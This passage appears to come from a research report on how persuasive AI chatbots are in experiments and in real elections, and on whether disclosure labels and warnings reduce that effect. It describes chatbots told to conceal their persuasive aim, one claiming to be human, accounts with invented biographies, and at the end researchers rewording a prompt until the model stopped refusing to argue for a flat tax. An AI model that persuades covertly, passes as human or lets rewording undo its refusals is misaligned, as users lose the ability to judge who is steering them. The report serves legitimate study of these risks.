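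The covert arguments may have had no effect. Their true effect could also be as large as 0.12 standard deviations, but that would be only a third of the effect of one open conversation. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for people's earlier opinions.

### Why the covert chatbot did so little

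Three things could have kept the effect small. The policy may rarely have come up, a hidden argument may be weaker than an open one, and opinions may have drifted back before Kalla measured them. As a rough guide, they multiply:

average effect = share of people who met the argument × effect of the argument × share of that effect that lasted

Fading alone can't explain the result. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If everyone in the covert group had received an argument as strong as the open one and kept 40% of its effect, the average effect would be 0.14 standard deviations (0.36 × 0.4), four times what Kalla found.

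Low exposure could easily account for the rest. People ask chatbots about work, recipes and homework, and many might go eight weeks without mentioning a particular economic policy. If a quarter of the participants encountered the covert argument, and it was as strong as the open one, the average would be 0.25 × 0.36 × 0.4, or 0.036, which is almost exactly the observed figure. But the average would be the same if everyone encountered an argument about a tenth to a quarter as strong. If low exposure is the explanation, a covert chatbot could be much more effective on a subject that its users raise every day.

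Other experiments suggest that a chatbot can persuade people while hiding its aim. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes a study of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In one condition, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone, and it still shifted some participants' beliefs. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots that collected petition signatures were also told to conceal their aim.

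In both of those studies, however, the whole conversation was about the subject. A covert chatbot that waits for an opening has to fit its argument into an answer to a different question. Someone who asks how a tariff will affect the price of a washing machine mainly wants to know the price, and a few slanted sentences can hold far fewer facts than nine minutes of debate. The hidden argument may have been weaker because it was shorter.

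Counting how often each participant raised the policy would help, but people who ask a chatbot about economic policy probably differ from those who don't. A cleaner experiment would randomly vary how often the chatbot brought up the policy.

### What one policy and one chatbot cannot show

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. His results are good evidence for this when a chatbot waits for one economic policy to come up, but weaker evidence when the topic is a candidate who is in the news every day or an obscure ballot measure on which most voters have no opinion yet.

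Participants also used a chatbot that the researcher had built. An assistant that someone chose and has relied on for years, or a companion chatbot, might have more influence. A slant across hundreds of subjects could also affect which problems seem important, and a question about one policy would not measure that.

A small effect can still matter if it reaches enough people. One percentage point among 10 million users would be 100,000 people. But this chatbot argued against whatever each person believed, so its effects on supporters and opponents of the policy would partly cancel out. A company that wanted to move the public in one direction could only win over the people who didn't already agree with it. Kalla's estimate is also too close to zero to establish that the effect is real.

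### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller described persuasion in 1992 as having two steps. A voter must first receive a message, by coming across it and paying attention, and then accepts or rejects it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, point out that most research on chatbots measures only acceptance, because researchers pay all participants to receive the message. They ran two experiments on acceptance and then tried to estimate how much it costs to get people to receive a message.

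The first experiment, with 5,198 participants, was about whether immigrants without legal status should be eligible for lower state college fees. Some people talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued in favor. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher describing excellent students who could not afford college, and a control group watched an unrelated video. On a five-point scale, the chatbot raised support for such policies by 0.36 points and the teacher's video raised it by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20.

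The chatbot claimed to be human in some conversations and said it was an AI in others. People were randomly assigned to one of the two versions, which used the same model to argue for the same policy. Which version they got made no difference to the immediate effect (0.00 points, with a margin of error of about 0.065) and almost none five weeks later. A bare claim to be human therefore seems to add little, though a detailed false biography, like those on the Zurich team's Reddit accounts, might add more.

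In the second experiment, 5,267 people either talked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, watched a real campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or were in a control group. The topics were college fees, transgender people's use of restrooms and the minimum wage. The advertisements did slightly better than the chatbot, by 0.06 points on the five-point scale. Newer models have done better than advertisements in similar experiments, but that improves only the second of Zaller's steps.

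To compare costs, Chen and colleagues divided the price of reaching one person by the share of those reached who would change their minds:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / lasting effect on those reached

In the first experiment, both the chatbot and the video raised support for lower fees by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The team used the 5 points as the lasting effect. For advertisements, they asked 12 experts how much of such an effect would remain outside a survey, where people can look away. The median answer was 14%, and the lowest was 1%. The team used 1%, which reduced the effect to 0.05 points.

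To find out how much a conversation costs, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. They also ran a version of the ads that offered $1 for the conversation, and calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific.

| Method | Cost of reaching one person | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 per view | 0.05 | $100 |
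| Chatbot, unpaid Meta users | $3.68 per conversation | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta users paid $1 | $2.64 per conversation | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific participants | $2.39 per conversation | 5 | $48 |

Running the model cost only about 5 cents per conversation. Nearly all the rest went on getting someone to take part.

The chatbots' lower cost in the table depends on an uneven assumption. The team cut the effect of advertisements by 99% to allow for real-world conditions but did not cut the effect of the chatbots. With the median expert's figure of 14%, the advertisements would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, since people who came through Meta engaged less than Prolific participants did. The team also counted a changed opinion about college fees as a vote. The calculation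 shows how the money is spent, but it is poor evidence that chatbots are the cheaper method.

The number of people willing to talk also limits how many voters a chatbot could persuade. Of the 8,253 Meta users who saw the paid offer, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking with all of them would persuade about 5,500.

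### Campaign chatbots in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns had already run into the same obstacle with phone calls. DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t* describes a congressional candidate in Ohio who tried AI phone calls in 2024. The software made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, and nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing the caller introduce itself as an AI volunteer.

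Before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, some campaigns tried using chatbots to text voters. According to KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), companies train these chatbots to sound like the candidate. A person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the chatbot takes over if the voter replies. Convos, one of these companies, advises campaigns to open with a short introduction and a question, because nobody reads long political texts any more. The company worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped for more than 100 in 2026, but by July it had about half that number.

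CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the chatbots work from material the campaign has approved and record what voters care about, and that only some of them try to change anyone's mind. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one, though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI". It is hard to say how many other candidates did, since the companies say their clients prefer not to talk about it. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* cites a survey in which 87% of campaigns and strategists used AI, but that figure isn't limited to conversations with voters.

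Vector Political, a firm that specialises in these conversations, told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million texts and held 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2 conversations for every 100 texts. Nobody has measured what these conversations did, so the table illustrates how many people would have changed their opinion on an issue if each conversation had the effect that Chen and colleagues measured in their first experiment.

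| Conversations that resemble the experiment | Persuaded immediately (13 points) | Still persuaded five weeks later (5 points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 35,000 | 4,550 | 1,750 |
| Only 15% of them | 680 | 260 |

The first row gives one lasting change for every 1,700 texts. The second row is probably more realistic, because a partner at the firm told KERA News that only 10% to 20% of the people who engage exchange ten or more texts. He also said that 5% to 10% of people reply, which is well above 1.2%. The gap may arise because the firm doesn't count short replies as conversations, or because it sends several texts to the same person.

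A newer model might double the numbers in the table, but they would still be small and spread over many elections. The illustration also leaves out getting existing supporters to vote or donate, which may be what campaigns want most from texting. The petition experiments suggest that a chatbot could help with this without changing anyone's opinion. But the figures on campaign texting come from companies that sell the service, and a count of conversations doesn't show whether they led anyone to vote who otherwise wouldn't have.

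### What voters heard when they asked

A voter who asks a chatbot about an election has already taken the first of Zaller's steps, at no cost to any campaign. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a team at Princeton, cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults, depending on the question, have used AI for election information, and 65% say they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes.

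The Princeton team audited what ChatGPT told 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races during the four days before the midterms. The users installed a browser extension that put the same kinds of questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Repeating the questions let the team measure how much the answers varied by chance. The team then had two language models rate each answer's slant from −3 (towards the Democrats) to +3 (towards the Republicans), without telling them which answers had used memory.

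With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, or less than 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. Answers for Democrats and Republicans moved apart by 0.19 standard deviations. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice recommended a candidate outright, and both used memory. The slant appeared mostly in what the answers emphasised. For Democratic users, for instance, the share of answers naming the Republican candidate first fell from 56% to 48% with memory on.

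These results are preliminary, and the team measured ChatGPT's answers, not users' opinions. The shift is small and favours the party a person already supports, so it would be more likely to reinforce a vote than to change one.

Candidates have begun trying to influence these answers. Marketplace describes a candidate for a transit board in the Denver area whose race the chatbots didn't recognise. He had profiles of himself and his opponents added to Ballotpedia, an election information website, so that chatbots could find them. This was harmless and probably useful to voters. A campaign could use the same method to spread a flattering account of its candidate, and voters would hear it from an assistant they had asked for neutral information.

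### AI advertisements and foreign accounts

Most of the known campaign spending on AI persuasion went to advertisements. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated ads backed by more than $187 million, up from about $50,000 in 2024. Republicans sponsored most of the ads. One showed James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, defacing a Bible with a crayon. Talarico won, and Democrats also won nationally.

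This doesn't show that the advertisements had no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without them. They may have narrowed some defeats or put voters off. CNA reports that many of them showed scenes too absurd to believe and that voters may have found them manipulative.

Like the Zurich team, foreign governments used invented people, but they had less success finding an audience. The analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from one another. A Russian operation, Doppelgänger, used more than 50 fake accounts and over 1,000 bots for posts aimed at the American, Israeli and French elections. A campaign linked to Iran published about 100 articles under the names of writers who didn't exist, mostly about relations between Iran and the United States.

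Accounts that mainly reply to each other may look like a crowd in agreement, but they can't put pressure on people who never see them. The warnings about AI swarms depend on the accounts getting inside real communities, which these operations mostly failed to do. Operations that succeeded would be harder to find, so the known cases probably understate how effective foreign influence is.

### Whether real-world persuasion is missing

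Two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that chatbots' success in persuasion experiments has not carried over outside them. If any campaign or intelligence agency can use a system that beats expert persuaders, he reasons, its effects ought to be visible by now. He finds none in the election, in campaign texting or on social media. He adds that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, from 2024, scored above 2 on a six-point scale for spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

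His explanation is that persuasion is unusually easy in experiments, because participants have agreed to listen and have no particular reason to distrust the chatbot. Simon also sees attention as a bigger obstacle than persuasiveness, and thinks changing an opinion someone already holds is harder still.

The weakest part of Tadepalli's case is his evidence from the polls. Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertisements, so he expected them to do better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But polls miss by several points for many ordinary reasons, and a video of a candidate with a crayon has little in common with a live conversation. Far too few chatbots held conversations to affect the totals, whether or not those conversations worked. Even on the generous assumptions in the illustration, one firm's texts changed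 fewer than 5,000 minds, which is too few to detect in any poll or election result.

His case is stronger on reach. Low reply rates, the Meta recruitment tests and the foreign accounts that talked to each other all suggest that reaching people is hard, and a more persuasive model wouldn't change that.

Some experts think the effects exist but have gone undetected. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told CNA that some attempts may come to light much later, and that people who were targeted have reasons to keep quiet. This is true of covert operations in general, and is a reason to be cautious about calling them harmless, but it isn't evidence that any particular one worked.

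Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University worries less about changed votes than about a gradual loss of trust in institutions, which election results can't measure. Kalla's experiment measured views on a policy, not trust, but its eight weeks were long enough for a slow change in those views to begin to show. He estimated an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. Opinions tend to drift back between conversations, so the effect is unlikely to keep growing at the same rate. If the effect is real and did grow that way for a year, it would reach 0.22, which is larger than the effect of many campaign messages.

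The best reply to Tadepalli is that nobody is known to have tried persuasion by chatbot on a large scale. A campaign has to pay for every conversation, while the company behind a popular assistant already has hundreds of millions of users who bring their own questions. Such a company could add an instruction to its system prompt in an afternoon, as xAI did with Grok. Kalla's covert chatbot is the closest test of this, and it had very little effect. But it could argue only when its subject came up, and a voter who asks an assistant which Senate candidate would do more about the cost of living has already raised the subject.

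## Telling users who is speaking and why

Someone who asks an assistant which Senate candidate would do more about the cost of living can't see the assistant's system prompt. The European Union and several American states now require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Companies could also warn users that the AI may be biased, tell them that it has instructions to change their minds, or explain how language models work. Researchers have tested all of these measures, and some reduce persuasion much more than others.

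A large reduction isn't necessarily good, because chatbots also argue for things that are true. These invented figures show how many points a chatbot might move opinions with an accurate case and with a misleading one:

| | Accurate case | Misleading case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Notice that makes people doubt everything | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Notice that helps people judge | 11 | 4 | 7 |

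Both notices protect people from the misleading case. But the notice that makes people doubt everything also halves the effect of the accurate case, so people are no better at telling the two apart. To find out which kind a notice is, researchers have to randomly assign both who sees the notice and whether the case is accurate or misleading. Only the smallest experiment on these notices came close to doing that.

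### Naming the speaker as an AI

In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages. They randomly assigned each reader to see a label naming an "expert AI model" as the author, a label naming a human policy expert, or no label.

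Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Although 92% of the people who saw a label believed it, the rise was just 0.11 points larger with the AI label than with no label (95% interval −1.73 to 1.96). Comparing the AI label with no label is most relevant to a labelling law, because most proposals would leave human writing unlabelled. But the word "expert" in the label may have offset some distrust of AI, so a plainer label might have had a different effect.

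In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a label in live conversations. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. They chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in earlier British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and reused the instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked best there. One group saw no notice, and another saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner throughout it.

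Support rose by 12.6 points without the label and by 13.1 points with it. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. But the label told participants almost nothing new, since at least 98% in every group said they had talked with an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one.

These results therefore provide little evidence about disguised accounts like those in the Reddit experiment, where users would have learned something new from a label. The closest evidence is the experiment in which Claude was no more persuasive when it claimed to be human, but Claude did not invent a life story to support its arguments.

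Labels do affect how people respond to images. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labeling an AI-generated image reduced people's belief in what it implied, by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. A likely reason is that a picture of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if a camera took it, while an argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. Personal testimony is more like the picture, so an AI label might weaken an invented story about working at a domestic violence shelter much more than it weakens a factual argument.

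An AI label can also make people discount good information. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research by Ji and Zhang in which labelling corrections of health misinformation as "AI-written" made them less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

### Warning that the speaker may be biased

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested warnings about bias on 2,144 Americans. Each participant held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Participants discussed one such belief for three rounds with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1), which was instructed to persuade them of the economists' view without making up evidence.

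Before the conversation, a computer randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. The first saw a blank waiting screen. The second read that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools and not as the final word. The third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth read the same message with facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

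Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86:

reduction in persuasion = 1 − (0.86 / 1.20) = 28%

The 95% interval runs from 16% to 40%. The version without Altman reduced persuasion by 23%, and the general notice about bias had no detectable effect. The strongest warning also lowered, from 34.4% to 22.1%, the share of people who gave up their mistaken belief entirely.

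The chatbot was defending the expert view and had instructions to be truthful, so the result is fairly good evidence that the warnings made people discount good arguments. People who read the strongest warning were still paying attention, since they wrote more and argued more with the chatbot, but their extra effort left them further from the economists' view.

DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that the model leaned left and Democrats that the same model leaned right, and supported both claims with true facts and genuine photographs. A politician could discredit an accurate assistant in the same way. Every participant talked with a chatbot that had the same instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that warnings are useless when a chatbot really is slanted.

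### Revealing the instructions

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the AI badge and a much more specific notice. It began, "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion", and named the position the chatbot would argue for. It also quoted some of the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, and said that the chatbot would use facts, data and expert opinions. A banner repeated the warning during the conversation.

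Among people who saw the notice, support rose by only 6.3 points. After adjustment for people's earlier opinions, the notice reduced persuasion by 6.83 points compared with the AI badge alone (95% interval 4.40 to 9.26). Participants who saw it also looked harder for flaws in the arguments and rated the chatbot as more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no notice.

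The estimated effect was in the same direction for all 60 policies, but the overall result is much stronger evidence than this agreement. Each policy had only about eight people in each group, so the researchers used a method that pulls every policy's estimate towards the overall average, which makes the estimates more likely to agree.

It is less clear which part of the notice worked. Learning that a chatbot has orders to conceal its purpose may make it seem dishonest, whatever it is arguing for. People who have just read that a chatbot is meant to change their opinion may also be reluctant to report that it did. The notice did not remove the chatbot's effect on opinions, which fits the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, in which participants knew the AI would try to persuade them and still changed their preferences.

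Every participant's chatbot had the same instructions, so the experiment can't show whether people discounted its weaker claims more than its stronger ones. But it makes sense to discount even true claims from a speaker told to take one side, because they are unlikely to be a fair sample, as with the five facts about the dock strike. A notice about the chatbot's instructions lets people make this correction, although nobody knows whether halving the effect is the right amount.

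### Explaining how language models work

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a short general warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that language models can sound confident when they are wrong, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. It did not describe what the chatbot in the experiment would do.

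In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, and some also read which side the chatbot had been instructed to take. This information made no significant difference. Combining both experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The paper had not been peer reviewed when they released it in September 2026.

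The percentage makes the effect sound larger than it was. The warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The average change without a warning was about 8 points, which would make the reduction a quarter instead of a half. Neither fraction is exact, because the averages weight the two experiments differently. Some of the 8 points may not have been persuasion, because the chatbot usually argued against people's first answers, and extreme answers tend to become more moderate anyway.

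This warning worked, but the general notice in the ChatGPT experiment did not. This may be because the warning said somebody might be steering the model on purpose, while the general notice said only that AI systems have flaws. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. General warnings also failed to protect people writing with a slanted autocomplete tool.

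The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI in general. Orchinik and Rand take this as a sign that the warning's effect was at least partly targeted, but it is weak evidence that the warning improved people's judgement. People could keep their overall trust in AI while giving less weight to everything a chatbot says about politics, including what is true. The experiments used questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so they can't show whether people resisted bad arguments more than good ones.

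Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a longer lesson in which people play the part of a language model. In their 15-minute tutorial, LLMimic, players first choose the next word in a text, as a model does in pre-training. They then learn about post-training by imitating sample answers and picking the better of two replies. A score shows how well their "training" is progressing. The tutorial also shows how a model can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

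The team randomly assigned people to the tutorial or to a video about the history of AI, and analysed the results of 274 participants. Each participant then chatted with one of three GPT-4o chatbots, with only imaginary money at stake. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without offering a cause, and one ran a hotel booking service that promoted certain hotels.

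The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the share of people persuaded divided by the share not persuaded, so the share persuaded fell by less than 42%. In the video group, 32.4% paid the chatbot that had no cause, and cutting the odds by 42% would lower that figure to about 22%. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = .045), so the true effect could be much smaller.

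This experiment came closest to comparing good persuasion with bad. Fewer people gave in to each of the three chatbots after the tutorial, including the one collecting for charity, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build resistance to legitimate persuasion too. Among the people who paid, the tutorial group gave more to the charity than the video group did ($71.81 against $62.45) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). That might be a sign of better judgement, but the comparison covers only the few people who paid, and the tutorial may have changed who paid.

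It is also unclear why the tutorial worked. It raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their understanding of AI, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion. The examples of manipulation may have mattered more than the lesson about training.

Changing the chatbot may be a more reliable way to reduce bad persuasion more than good than warning its users. When Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be accurate, its case for conspiracy theories weakened far more than its case against them. No experiment on notices to users has found such a clear difference.

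### What disclosure costs a campaign

A campaign that admits to using a persuasive chatbot may also lose goodwill. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign on the other side of that issue that wanted to talk with them. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or a chatbot would hold the conversation, and whether its purpose was to inform or to persuade.

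The table shows how each change affected people's answers on seven-point scales:

| Answer | Chatbot instead of person, US | Chatbot instead of person, UK | Persuading instead of informing, US | Persuading instead of informing, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Outreach has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Outreach threatens my freedom to decide | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
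| I would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |
| I would take part | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.18 | −0.23 |

Every difference in the first five rows was statistically significant. In the last row, only the British drop for persuasive outreach was significant. People objected to the chatbot mainly because they saw it as an improper way to campaign, and to the persuasive aim mainly because they saw it as a threat to their freedom. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expected the penalty for a persuasive chatbot to be larger than the two separate penalties added together, but it wasn't. In Britain, the combined penalty was smaller than the sum on four of the six measures.

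Nobody in this experiment talked with a campaign, so people's answers about whether they would take part are a poor guide to what they would do. Nearly everyone hung up on the Ohio candidate's AI phone calls, though some would have hung up on a human volunteer too.

In the later experiment with real conversations, revealing the chatbot's instructions made people think worse of the campaign and support stronger penalties against it. The AI badge did not lower their opinion of the campaign. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the earlier experiment compared a chatbot with a person, while the badge experiment compared a labelled chatbot with an unlabelled one that people already recognised as AI.

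Campaigns therefore have little reason to disclose voluntarily. A full notice could halve a chatbot's effect and damage the campaign's reputation, while a competitor that kept quiet would avoid both problems. This may be why the companies that sell texting chatbots say their clients prefer not to talk about using them.

### What the law requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't prescribe how the notice should look. According to FEDIL's *AI Act update enforcement begins as the digital omnibus reshapes the timeline*, breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

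Amendments to the Act, known as the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and caused some confusion about these dates. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which had also been due in August, until at least December 2027, but kept the duty to identify chatbots in place. According to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the one delay within Article 50 gives companies more time to mark the text, images, audio and video generated by systems that were already on the market before 2 August.

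Article 50 thus requires roughly the notice that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. The rule still has a point, because people may want to know whether they are talking to a machine even if the answer doesn't affect their opinions. The notice could also matter more when a chatbot would otherwise pass for a person. But a chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy, like the one Kalla tested, could identify itself as an AI in every conversation and still hide its aim.

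Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a different EU law, Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to be labeled as such and to name their sponsors. If an advertiser uses personal data to choose its audience, the advertisement must also explain the main criteria. This law doesn't cover AI chatbots. Similar notices for persuasive chatbots would depend on operators honestly describing the instructions they give the chatbots, so the researchers argue that the notices should be binding and open to audit.

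American rules vary by state. MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026* lists Utah, California, Colorado and Maine among the states that have passed or amended laws to ensure users know when they are talking to an AI. Washington's chatbot law takes effect in January 2027, according to Axios' *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots* (2026). The law lets individuals sue over violations, which critics say will leave companies unsure how to comply.

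Election laws on AI mostly address political deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video. These laws could apply to a fabricated video of a candidate, but not to a chatbot that argues with voters by text. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counts 31 states with such laws, although courts have blocked some of them. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive political deepfakes even when they carry a disclaimer.

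Nevada's law is broader. Carson Now reports that, from January 2026, candidates and campaigns there must disclose any use of AI in election material about candidates or parties. It is less clear whether a chatbot's reply to one voter counts as election material. These exchanges usually begin with a text from a person, so voters would learn something new from an identity notice.

### Statements made in a role

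Knowing that a speaker is an AI doesn't tell a user whether it is playing a part. If a user asks a model to speak as Darwin and it says that the aether exists, the statement is a performance of what Darwin would have said, and the user knows not to take it as the assistant's own answer. If the user asks the ordinary assistant about the aether, the reply is sincere in a practical sense, because the assistant presents it as true and the user can fairly complain if it is false.

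With a human speaker, the difference depends partly on what the speaker believes. That test is hard to apply to a language model because researchers have not settled whether its internal activity amounts to belief. A more practical test is whether the user knows about the role. In their experiment, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr instructed GPT-5.6 Terra to "adopt the role of a canvasser" and to keep its aim secret. Some participants saw a notice quoting these instructions, which showed them that the model's statements were part of a performance, but those who saw no notice, or only the AI badge, had no way to know this.

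A developer can also train a model to refuse some roles. When the team tested the chatbot's opening messages, the model refused in 5 of 10 runs to argue for a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". In one refusal, it said it couldn't help campaign for a particular tax policy. The team changed the wording to say that some people on lower incomes "may pay more tax", and the model then argued for the policy in all 10 runs. The team reported refusals for only this one of the 60 positions, although every prompt told the model to hide its aim.
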